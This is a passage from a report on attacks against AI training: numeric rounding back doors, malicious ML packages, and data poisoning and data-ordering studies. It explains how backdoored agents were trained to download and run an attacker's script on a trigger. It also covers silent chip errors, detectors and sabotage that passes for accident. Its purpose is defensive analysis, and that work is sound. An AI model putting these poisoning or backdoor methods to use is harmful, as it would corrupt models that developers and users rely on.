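| A40 | 94% / 69% | 100% / 90% | 100% / 97% |
| Quadro RTX 6000 | 94% / 66% | 100% / 96% | 100% / 99% |

Both 75% figures arise because, on ResNet-18, the attack always succeeded on three of the four pairs and always failed on the pair of the ordinary and the divided A100, which produced exactly the same numbers. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

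On the Vision Transformer, the first step, creating the tie, succeeded on its own in 56% of attempts, and adding both kinds of small change raised this to 96%. The attack still worked more than half the time with four chosen pictures in one model, but became ineffective with more.

The researchers tried several defences:

- Adding noise to the input worked once the noise exceeded about a thousand times the smallest difference that the number format can represent.
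- Processing several pictures at once stopped some of the back doors and left others untouched.
- Switching part of the calculation to a less precise number format cut the success rate to between 10% and 25%.
- Fine-tuning was the most effective. After a single training step on clean data, the back door survived in 6% of the Vision Transformers, 0.3% of the ResNets and none of the EfficientNets.

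This is a weak way to corrupt a training run, because the back door disappears after one more step and so would have to be inserted at the very end. It mainly endangers people who download a finished model and use it unchanged. In this scenario the attacker is the model's supplier and the chips have not been tampered with, so avoiding foreign accelerators would not help.

Möller and colleagues tested only NVIDIA hardware, but they expect the differences between manufacturers to be larger, because the software differs as well as the chip. In principle, someone could publish a model that passes every test on NVIDIA's accelerators but makes a chosen mistake on Huawei's Ascend, or the reverse. Rounding differences also make it harder to check a training run by repeating it on another machine, because the two results may not match exactly even if nobody has tampered with either run.

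### What attackers have done with AI packages

Attackers have repeatedly got malicious code onto the machines of people who build AI models. One example is the fake "torchtriton" package of 2022, which SC Media reports affected people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December. The PyTorch team learned of it on the afternoon of the 30th. The malicious program ran only when the user's own code loaded the package, not when PyTorch itself started.

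The package then read files in the user's home directory, including the folder that normally holds the keys for logging in to other machines. Constantinescu, writing for the security company Bitdefender, says it sent the files out in encrypted queries to the domain name system, the internet's address book. PyTorch's maintainers replaced the dependency with one called "pytorch-triton" and took over the old name so nobody else could use it. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator denied malicious intent and said the collected data had been deleted, but outsiders cannot easily verify either claim.

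The genuine Triton is a compiler for GPU programs that PyTorch uses to speed up models, so whoever controlled the fake version could have tried a compiler back door like the one in *ImpNet*. They took files instead. Stolen keys could still lead to altered training later if they gave the attacker access to a company's code repository or cluster.

Ready-made models can also carry malicious code. Python's Pickle, a common format for storing them, can contain instructions that run as soon as somebody opens the file. Smith and Ingram recount that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that others were still turning up in early 2025 despite new safeguards. These files attack the computer that loads them, so the model inside may be normal. Keras, a library for building models, added a safe mode against a similar problem, but an attacker can bypass it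 with a file in an older format, which Keras still accepts for compatibility.

The most serious vulnerability that Smith and Ingram mention was in TensorFlow, Google's counterpart to PyTorch. Misconfigurations in its automated build system would have let an outsider publish malicious releases under the project's name. Researchers reported the problem, and Smith and Ingram cite no attack that used it. In December 2024, an attacker did compromise releases of Ultralytics, a popular package for training image models, and used the victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

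There is no report that an attacker changed what a model learned in any of these cases. The known attackers took passwords, keys and files, or computing power, which they could sell or use immediately, whereas a corrupted model is valuable only to someone with a particular victim in mind.

But this record is probably less complete for attacks that alter training. A program that steals files has to send them somewhere, and a cryptocurrency mining program uses a lot of electricity, so a network or system administrator can notice either one. A few extra lines in a loss function send nothing out, and a developer might never find out that somebody had added them. The lack of known cases is therefore only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened.

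### CUDA, CANN and published source code

NVIDIA and Huawei, the two big suppliers in the dispute over foreign chips, also provide the software that runs on their chips. NVIDIA's is called CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent for its Ascend chips is CANN. NVIDIA publishes the source code of some parts, including its driver's Linux kernel modules and NCCL, the library that GPUs use to exchange gradients. But it supplies the cuBLAS library and the last stage of its compiler only as binaries.

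Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish CANN's source code. The following month Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said that by the end of the year the company would publish most of CANN in full, but open only the interfaces to the compiler and the virtual instruction set. Those interfaces let other programs use the two components without showing how they work. Under that plan, a customer could read more of Huawei's software than of NVIDIA's, but could not read the compiler's source code, and a compiler is one of the best places to hide a back door.

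Crude tampering is risky for an attacker when the code is published. If a library contained a second loss function, or a check for an odd pattern of "and"s, any of thousands of users might notice it, and it would be hard to pass off as a mistake. Customers can also remove functions they don't want. But someone has to read the code, and these libraries are large and change constantly.

Reading the source code also reveals little about the program a customer installs, because the supplier may have built it from different code. A customer can compile the source and compare the result with the supplier's version, but the two will match only if the supplier has set up the build process to produce identical output every time. The compiler can also insert a back door. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that put a back door into a login program and copied this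 behavior into any new version of itself, even when the source code of both the login program and the compiler was clean. Clifford and colleagues cite his demonstration as the forerunner of their own.

Firmware is another gap, since an open library still depends on whatever code runs inside the accelerator. Even complete openness would not stop the attack by Chen and colleagues, which used unaltered versions of two open-source compilers, PyTorch's and TVM. Reading every line of both would reveal nothing malicious, because the back door comes from the weights and from ordinary rounding.

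## Poisoned and reordered training data

An attacker who controls neither the training code nor the compiler may still be able to corrupt the training data in one of three ways. The attacker can publish hostile material where a developer is likely to collect it, such as on a web page. They can alter the data after it is collected, either in storage or on the way to the accelerators. Or they can leave every example intact but feed the examples to the model in a harmful order.

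An attacker can publish hostile material without controlling any part of the stack, so this attack threatens a model trained on American chips as much as one trained on Chinese chips. To alter or reorder the data after it has been collected, the attacker must control a component that handles it, such as a drive or the data loader.

### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data. Language models learn from billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so even 0.1% would be a huge amount of text to plant. The study, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest on data poisoning to date, according to the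 AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. According to Anthropic, the trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. The researchers wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

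The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text's tokens are improbable. If the trigger raises it by more than 50, the text is noticeably worse. One hundred documents were never enough. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, ending at about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the results for different model sizes were hard to tell apart.

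The poisoned share of the training data was tiny. The researchers gave each model about 20 tokens of text per weight, so for the largest one:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion weights × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

For the smallest model, which learned from 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as high. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text. Clean text also rarely contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to make a model unlearn what the trigger means.

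In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The main experiment has important limits. Producing gibberish does little harm and is easy to teach, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant back doors that affect code or bypass safety training. A model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. The researchers also did not test whether the back door survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that back door.

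### Newer tests of the number

*TARE* (2026) again found that 250 documents were enough to create a back door, using a different experimental set-up and a model with 410 million weights. With 50 documents, the back door worked 56% to 79% of the time, depending on the run and how strictly the researchers counted success. With 250, it worked every time, and adding more did not strengthen it. This supports the figure of 250, but a test on one small model can't show that the figure stays constant as models grow.

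Other back doors need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a model with 4 billion weights so that a trigger makes it issue a hidden tool call (an instruction to another program). The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750, even when these made up almost half the data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

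Clean data can help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to teach a back door by itself, yet teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. From the contrast, the model learns that the trigger distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones. A developer who inspects examples one at a time can therefore underestimate what the whole dataset will teach.

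The most worrying of the new experiments is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), because the back door was harmful and survived post-training. The researchers trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The attacker could add text only to the pretraining data. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model again.

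One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, for example on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a target company's computers. The table shows the results with 0.1% poison after all the clean post-training. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

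| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never produced the command without the trigger. These results come from documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as a manual or a programmer's note might. Mock conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger worked far less well, succeeding only 3.2% of the time with the file path on the largest model. Plain prose is also harder to filter out.

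However, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-weight model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, so the success rate per attempt could be as low as one in 2,300. With about 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8% of prompts. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is probably noise. Hu and colleagues did not test small amounts of poison with the file path, which was by far the stronger trigger. The 250-document result therefore does not yet extend to a dependable, harmful back door in a finished product, but the rise with model size is a bad sign for larger models.

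### Poison from the open web

An outsider has to get the poison into the dataset in the first place. Buying expired web domains, which Vassilev and colleagues describe, is one way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined another, posting comments automatically under other people's web pages. They estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data by multiplying three probabilities:

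0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

The first number is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of comments that remain when software extracts the text from a page, and the third is the share that pass the developer's filters for language, quality and obvious junk. To get 250 documents into the dataset, an attacker would need to comment on about 190,000 pages (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues think automated tools could do this, but they did not post on real websites, and some sites may have protections against bots that their method could not detect. They also used the filters of one openly published dataset, and an AI company's filters may be stricter.

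Graf and colleagues then trained models on text that favoured one brand over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred the favoured brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After clean instruction tuning, the rates were 54.0% and 51.3%. Smaller models kept more of the bias, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for their back door. One possible reason is that instruction tuning affects how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about brands, but rarely changes a rule that applies only after an unusual trigger.

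Developers can make it harder to poison web data by removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, or looking for text that appears in a later copy of a page but not an earlier one. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage because the attacker must choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the model. It also considers getting access to the dataset harder for attackers than producing enough poisoned documents. An attacker who controls the data loader already has that access.

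### The same examples in a harmful order

Each gradient depends on the weights that earlier steps produced, so the order of the examples affects what a model learns. Take a model with a single weight w that starts at 0. Half its examples pull w towards 1 and half towards −1, so the best value is 0. At each step, w moves a fraction η of the way towards the current example's target:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η × (target − w(t))

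Let η = 0.01, with 100 examples of each kind. If the two kinds alternate, starting with a target of 1, w ends at about −0.004. If all the examples with target 1 come first, w ends at about −0.40, because the later examples partly overwrite the earlier ones. Developers normally shuffle the data so that such effects roughly cancel, but they seldom check that the shuffling was random.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that reorders training data to disrupt stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the method of adjusting a model's weights after each randomly chosen batch of examples. The attacker's code sits in the data pipeline, for example in the drive, the storage software or the loader, and needs no access to the victim's model. During the first epoch (one full pass through the data), it passes the examples on unchanged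 and trains a small model of its own on them. From then on, it uses that model's errors to rank the examples by difficulty and serves them in a harmful order, such as from easiest to hardest.

The researchers tried four such orders on two collections of small photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100, and on a collection of news stories. The table shows the range of accuracy on new examples, measured at each model's best point during training.

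| What the attacker did | Photographs, 10 categories | Photographs, 100 categories | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 75.6% | 90.9% |
| Changed the order of whole batches | 78–80% | 51–54% | 90–92% |
| Moved examples between batches | 26–31% | 18–31% | 57–89% |

When the attacker moved examples between batches, the photograph models reached their best accuracy in the first epoch, while the attacker was only observing. After that, they did little better than guessing. Changing the order of whole batches did less damage but was harder to notice, because accuracy on the training photographs stayed above 99%. This second attack relied on reusing the batches from the first epoch. When the attacker reordered fresh random batches in each epoch, accuracy at sorting photographs into 10 categories fell by about one percentage point or less.

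A short attack can also waste a lot of computing time. In one test, the attacker reordered the data only in the tenth epoch, and the model was still three percentage points less accurate at epoch 100.

Shumailov and colleagues even planted back doors using only genuine, correctly labelled photographs. The attacker calculates the gradient that a batch of poisoned pictures would produce, then looks for genuine pictures with nearly the same combined gradient:

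choose the genuine batch that minimises ‖g(poisoned batch) − g(genuine batch)‖

The double bars denote the distance between the two gradients. The method repeats some pictures and omits others, so it changes the mix as well as the order. If the attacker could read the victim's model, a back door triggered by a flag-like pattern worked 69% to 91% of the time on average, depending on batch size. Without that access, it worked 49% to 68% of the time. A trigger of nine white lines worked at most 34% of the time, compared with about 10% by chance. Both triggers affected 30% of the picture, so a person would easily notice them.

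In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), an attacker placed a short, deliberately ordered sequence of examples at the start of training on a 60,000-example dataset. This modestly reduced the model's accuracy but did not stop it from learning.

Nobody appears to have demonstrated an ordering attack on a large language model. The 2021 news test used a small classifier, and the attack had little effect there unless it moved examples between batches. The method would also need changes, because developers often show a language model most of its text only once. The attacker couldn't use a first epoch to observe the data and would have to rank the documents in advance. Batches for large models also contain far more text, which makes it harder to find one whose average gradient points in a chosen direction. Reordering text to waste some of the training computation seems feasible, but using it to create a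 back door is still speculative.

### A compromised data loader

On a rented cluster, the cloud company usually runs the storage and network, and may also supply the data loader. On a foreign-built cluster that the developer operates, the builder supplies at least the firmware of the drives and network cards. Any of these components, like a compromised DPU, could substitute documents unless it handles only encrypted data.

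The 250 documents of the October 2025 study contain 420,000 tokens, which occupy only about 1.7 megabytes at four bytes per token. The 100 million poisoned tokens that Hu and colleagues used would need about 400 megabytes, too much for most firmware but easy to hide on a server's disk. No one seems to have published a demonstration of such a substitution on a real training cluster. But the same documents should have the same effect, because a document's origin doesn't change how the model trains on it.

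A malicious loader can insert exactly 250 poisoned documents into one customer's training run, after all filtering is done. It can also insert them near the end of training, so that little clean data follows. An outsider who poisons the open web might have to comment on 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and would not know which developers had collected them.

A compromised data loader can also reach private data. Companies usually select their post-training data themselves, and the public can't add to it. A loader that handles this stage could add the thousand or so examples that *SilentCall*'s back door required, and there would be less later training that might remove the back door. This is the strongest reason to worry about who runs the cluster. A hostile government could try the same attack on public web text without supplying any hardware, so avoiding foreign chips would not prevent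 it.

### File fingerprints and logs

Hashes can protect data files the same way they protect checkpoints. The developer calculates them on a trusted machine before uploading the dataset, stores them off the cluster, and compares them with the hashes the cluster calculates before training. But a web page that was already poisoned when the developer collected it will still match its hash. Checking file hashes also doesn't verify the order in which the loader serves the examples, or whether it serves them all.

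A log of what the loader served can cover the order. For each batch, the loader calculates a new hash from the previous hash and the contents of the batch:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), batch t)

Here H is the hash function and h(t) is the value after batch t. Changing a single document or swapping two batches changes every later value. If the developer fixes the shuffling in advance by recording the number that starts the random generator, a trusted machine can prepare the same batches and calculate what the final value should be. This requires reading all the data again, but it takes far less computation than retraining the model. It also lets developers show where the randomness in their batches came from, as Shumailov and colleagues demand.

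Both methods fail if the machine that calculates the hashes is compromised. It can read the correct batch, add its hash to the log and then send a different batch to the accelerators. The log will still match the developer's calculation because it records the batch that should have been sent. Calculating the hash on the accelerator would leave fewer opportunities to swap the data, but the developer would then have to trust the accelerator's firmware and drivers.

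An independent record of what the accelerators received would be better, even if it covered only part of the run. Suppose an attacker puts one poisoned document into each of 250 batches, and the developer captures a random 1% of batches and compares them with the original data. The chance of catching a poisoned batch is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the attacker puts all 250 documents into 10 batches, the chance falls to about 10%. But Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when they made up a large part of a batch. The developer must also choose which batches to capture in a way the compromised machine can't predict, or the machine will send the correct data for those batches.

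## Calculation errors that raise no alarm

Even if the right data arrives in the right order, a training run can go wrong because of silent data corruption, which is when a chip makes errors, usually by accident, without reporting them. These accidents are the best available evidence of what a sabotaged chip could do to a large model. A saboteur could also pass off deliberate errors as accidents.

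### Why chips miscalculate, and how often

Most of these errors come from chips that work when they leave the factory and deteriorate later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from the clusters of ByteDance, a Chinese technology company. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults. Another quarter appeared in the first two months, a further 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. According to the GPU maker's analysis, heavy use probably changes the electrical resistance of the circuits until some calculations come out wrong. Radiation can also flip a bit in a healthy chip, but such an error doesn't recur.

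Error-correcting memory offers little protection, because it only checks that stored data stays the same. If an arithmetic unit produces a wrong result, the memory stores it unchanged. The defective GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts all looked normal.

The errors are also erratic. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated one multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty ByteDance GPU. The correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU with a known fault, only one run differed from the others.

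Google and Meta published the first well-known figures for large training runs. In 2023, Google estimated that silent corruption affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta reported six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs. That was about 1.4% of the run's unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). Meta has also estimated that about one device in a thousand has a fault that causes silent corruption, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*.

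The newest figures come from ByteDance. In July 2026, Lei and colleagues reported 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure. Thirteen occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after the company had started removing the faulty GPUs. The overall rate was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Meta's figure works out at one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but Meta counted only interruptions, so it probably missed some errors that did not interrupt training.

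### From one flipped bit to every copy of the model

Developers train most large models partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Its value is:

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

Here S is the sign bit, E is the exponent field read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and F is the fraction field read as a whole number from 0 to 127. (E = 0 and E = 255 have special meanings, such as zero and infinity.) The number 0.5 has S = 0, E = 126 and F = 0.

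Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes F to 1:

0.5 × (1 + 1/128) ≈ 0.504

Flipping the highest exponent bit instead adds 128 to E:

2^(254 − 127) = 2¹²⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸

A single wrong bit can change a number by less than 1%, make it enormous, or shrink it almost to zero. For example, the second-highest exponent bit of 0.5 is 1, and flipping it to 0 divides the number by 2⁶⁴.

If the error is in one machine's gradient, averaging over N machines divides it by N. With 10,000 machines, the small error above shifts the average by about 0.0000004, which is negligible. The large error shifts it by 1.7 × 10³⁴, and no realistic number of machines would make that harmless.

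Developers usually limit such shocks with gradient clipping. The software calculates the gradient's norm, ‖G‖, by squaring all its entries, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the norm exceeds a threshold τ, the software shrinks every entry in proportion:

clipped gradient = gradient × τ / ‖G‖

Suppose the clipping threshold τ is 1, the correct gradient has a norm of about 1, and a fault changes one entry to 1,000. Clipping reduces the bad entry to about 1 and every correct entry to a thousandth of its size. The update is then no larger than usual, but it points almost entirely in the wrong direction.

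An even larger error can reduce the whole gradient to zero. The square of 1.7 × 10³⁴ is too big for a 32-bit number, so the computer would normally treat the norm as infinite. Since τ/∞ = 0, clipping then sets every entry to zero. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao observed this on a single GPU in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). They point out that in a large run, one faulty machine could undo the work of thousands of others for that step. The weights would still change a little, because the update rule also uses momentum, a running average of earlier gradients.

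### Training on machines that were really faulty

To measure the effect of real faults, Ma and colleagues paired each of their 15 faulty machines with a healthy one and trained identical models on both. They fixed the order of every operation so that healthy machines gave exactly the same results and any difference had to come from the fault.

In the first experiment, researchers compared each faulty machine's results with a healthy machine's after each block of calculations, then overwrote the faulty results with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 faulty machines made errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation wrong, and the least affected of the twelve got fewer than one in 100 trillion wrong. In the second experiment, the researchers compared the gradients from a single training step. The error was never more than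 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

In the third experiment, the errors were left to accumulate. The loss was almost identical on the faulty and healthy machines, but the weights gradually drifted apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model began to drift quickly too. Most models drifted at a similar speed, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. It seems that even a tiny error can put training on a different path, which then depends mainly on the training itself.

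Calculation errors can change how a model trains without making it less accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, to answer multiple-choice questions. On a reading test called CosmosQA, the model from a healthy machine scored 90.8%. All but one of the models from faulty machines scored about the same and disagreed with it on at most 6.2% of the answers, less than the 6.7% that changed when the data was shuffled differently on a healthy machine.

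The remaining model got every question wrong. Its loss had jumped near the end of training, too late to recover. Models trained on two other machines had similar jumps earlier in the run, but recovered with further training. The machine that produced the useless model performed normally on other tasks, so the harm depended on when the error occurred and what the model was learning. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on faulty hardware, found that the harm also depends strongly on how stable the training is.

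These experiments probably overstate the effect of one bad machine in a large cluster, because each model trained entirely on a faulty machine, with no gradients from healthy machines to dilute the errors. But the experiments were short and used fairly small models, so they could have missed damage that takes months to appear.

### Injected faults and repeated steps

Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on an NVIDIA L40S GPU while training language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. This let them choose the bit, the calculation and the time of each error.

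In an initial test of all the bit positions, only flips in the exponent measurably worsened the model. Errors in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, usually faded quickly, but errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, were much more harmful. The gradient's norm was normally about 2, but some faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity.

The frequency of faults also affected the loss. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 4.33 with a fault in one of every hundred steps, 4.77 with one in every ten, and 7.38 with a fault at every step. A fault once in a thousand steps had no visible effect, but that meant only about one fault in the whole run.

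The researchers then built a detector that monitors R, the typical size of the changes to the weights. It raises an alarm if R changes too suddenly from one step to the next:

|R(t) − R(t−1)| > μ / (α × √ΔG)

Here μ is the average change in R during the early part of training, α sets the sensitivity, and ΔG is the increase in the gradient's norm since the previous step. The researchers chose α = 0.05. With that setting, the detector raises an alarm if R changes by more than 20 times the average when the norm rises by 1, or by more than twice the average when the norm rises by 100. After an alarm, the program repeats the step.

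In the main test, each model was trained for 10,000 steps, with a fault injected about once every 100 steps. Each fault lasted one to five steps. The table shows the final loss.

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspicious steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

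The damaged models were 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind, or roughly 30 to 40 steps per fault, even though the increases look small. The detector slowed training by only about 1%. However, faults were far more frequent than in a real cluster, and the researchers turned them off whenever the program repeated a step, whereas a permanently defective chip might make the same mistake again.

### Errors that hardly affect the loss

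The most visible errors aren't always the most harmful. *TrainSDC*, by researchers from Zhejiang University and Huawei, compares faults in different parts of a language model. The model computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the queries with the keys to determine which tokens are relevant to each other, then combines the values accordingly.

The researchers corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two models with about 130 million weights each. Faults in the attention values caused large jumps in the loss that mostly faded. Faults in the queries and keys barely changed the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. The model compares queries with keys, then converts the results into shares that add up to 1. This conversion hides the size of the error, but the model still learns from the wrong tokens. In the backward pass, the location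 of the fault made much less difference.

*TrainSDC* proposes three protections. One calculates the queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. Another checks whether the numbers in selected layers grow much more on one machine than on the others, and repeats the step if a machine differs too much from the median.

The third protection makes bit flips in the gradients less harmful. Gradients are usually small, so many of their exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of these to 1 makes the gradient larger. For example, a gradient of 2⁻¹⁶, about 0.000015, has E = 111. Flipping the exponent bit worth 16 raises E to 127 and the gradient to 1. The researchers therefore multiply the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same amount afterwards. This raises the example gradient to 0.5, with E = 126, where the same bit is already 1. Flipping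 that bit makes the gradient almost zero, which does much less harm.

Tests of the protections used two models, with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion weights, and six NVIDIA A100s. When ten numbers were corrupted at almost every step, the unprotected models finished with a loss about 0.02 higher than normal, while the protected models' loss was practically unchanged. With 100,000 corrupted numbers each time, training without protection broke down, while the protected models' loss rose by less than 0.001. The protections slowed training by 1.65% on the larger model and 6.76% on the smaller one.

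In the same tests, Altenbernd and colleagues' detector slowed training by 11% to 12% and removed less than half of the damage from the smaller faults. The developers of a competing method ran these tests, so the difference between the two methods may be smaller if others ran the comparison. Still, the results suggest that the 1% slowdown Altenbernd and colleagues measured depends on the set-up.

The system at ByteDance has had the most realistic test. Training already repeats some calculations to save memory, and the system compares the two results. It also checks sums of the rows and columns in a sample of matrix multiplications. The system slowed training by 0.86%, and other checks found only one faulty GPU that it had missed. It also found all eight machines in a set with known faults, while the GPU maker's tests found two. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the maker because the eight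 machines had already passed such tests before they entered the cluster.

### Could sabotage pass for an accident?

Accidental faults show that a chip can miscalculate for a long time without anyone noticing, and that this can ruin a model, but not that a chip can train a chosen behaviour into a model. The faulty machines in these experiments produced models that were slightly different, worse or useless, and there is no sign that any of these models learned a particular response to a trigger. In the training attacks by Cai and colleagues, by contrast, the attacker had to choose which pictures or bits to disturb.

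Sabotage by false arithmetic has a precedent, though not in AI training. Fast16, malware from about 2005, altered the results of programs for precise calculation and physical simulation. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) calls it almost certainly the work of a state, probably the United States, and says the target was Iran. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) considers it plausible that Iranian scientists' use of LS-DYNA, a program for simulating physical events, made them a target. The malware changed software, not chips. Its creators evidently thought wrong results could do more damage than a crash, because the victims might trust them.

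An attacker trying to degrade a training run could exploit how engineers react to strange results. Zheng and colleagues report that ByteDance's engineers tended to suspect their own code first and could spend days or weeks looking for a bug that wasn't there. In one case, they started a run ten times from the same checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of the runs, at different steps. They later traced the problem to a defective GPU.

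A single sabotaged accelerator would probably be mistaken for a worn-out one. But its effect would be limited, since averaging dilutes small errors and large ones are likely to be noticed. Frequent errors would do more damage but would also be easier to detect. The best target might be the queries and keys, where errors do lasting damage without much effect on the loss. But the chip would probably need help from the compiler or driver to identify the queries and keys.

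When a program repeats a step on an ordinary faulty chip, the second result usually differs from the first, which reveals the fault. A trojan, however, can make exactly the same mistake every time. In that case, neither the repeated steps of Altenbernd and colleagues nor the double calculation in *TrainSDC* would detect it, but comparing the chip's results with those from a healthy chip would.

Running the same calculation on two groups of machines and comparing the results won't reveal an error if every chip contains the same trojan. Zheng and colleagues, who use this method, acknowledge that it can't resolve a case in which all the groups are wrong in the same way. They consider this unlikely because accidental faults are rare and independent, but a malicious designer could put an identical trojan in every chip. The developers of the Fast16 malware seem to have wanted matching errors too.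 According to Eventus Security's *Fast16 Malware Targets High-Precision Computing Systems*, it was meant to give equivalent wrong results across a whole facility, so checking a result on a second computer there would have seemed to confirm it.

Such uniformity would also be the strongest sign of sabotage, if the operator had a trustworthy result to compare with. Accidental faults differ from chip to chip. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to execution unit 94 of a GPU and another to unit 81 of a different GPU. If dozens of chips gave the same wrong answer to the same calculation, ordinary wear would be a very unlikely cause. A design mistake could also produce this pattern, so the operator would still have to find the circuit or code responsible.

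The timing of errors could also help distinguish a trojan from wear. Faults from wear appear over many months, whereas a trojan with a counter might start causing errors in every chip after the same number of operations. Chips that a company bought together and used equally hard could also start failing around the same time, but they are very unlikely to do so within the same hour.

An attacker could avoid both patterns by making the circuits wear out early, as *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* describes. Each chip would then fail in its own way and at its own time, and only the number of failures would look odd. At ByteDance's rate of 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs should have about eight faulty GPUs in 90 days. If the faults were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be about one in 4,000. But a bad production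 batch or poor cooling could also cause that many, and an operator would need reliable fault rates for the same model of GPU to know that the number was unusual.

Some behaviour that seems suspicious is normal for a faulty chip. A trojan's author would want it to stay inactive during tests and cause errors only with certain data, but worn-out chips behave the same way. Zheng and colleagues found that two defective GPUs made fewer errors under detailed monitoring, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of the calculations. An error that disappears when somebody looks for it is therefore weak evidence of sabotage.

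Operators may also lose the evidence before anyone considers sabotage. Their priority is to remove the faulty machine and restart the run, and the machines in Ma and colleagues' study were due to go back into service after repair. To be able to recognise sabotage, an operator would have to record the exact inputs and wrong outputs from each incident and keep some of the defective chips.

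## Back doors found in real equipment, and accusations that were not borne out

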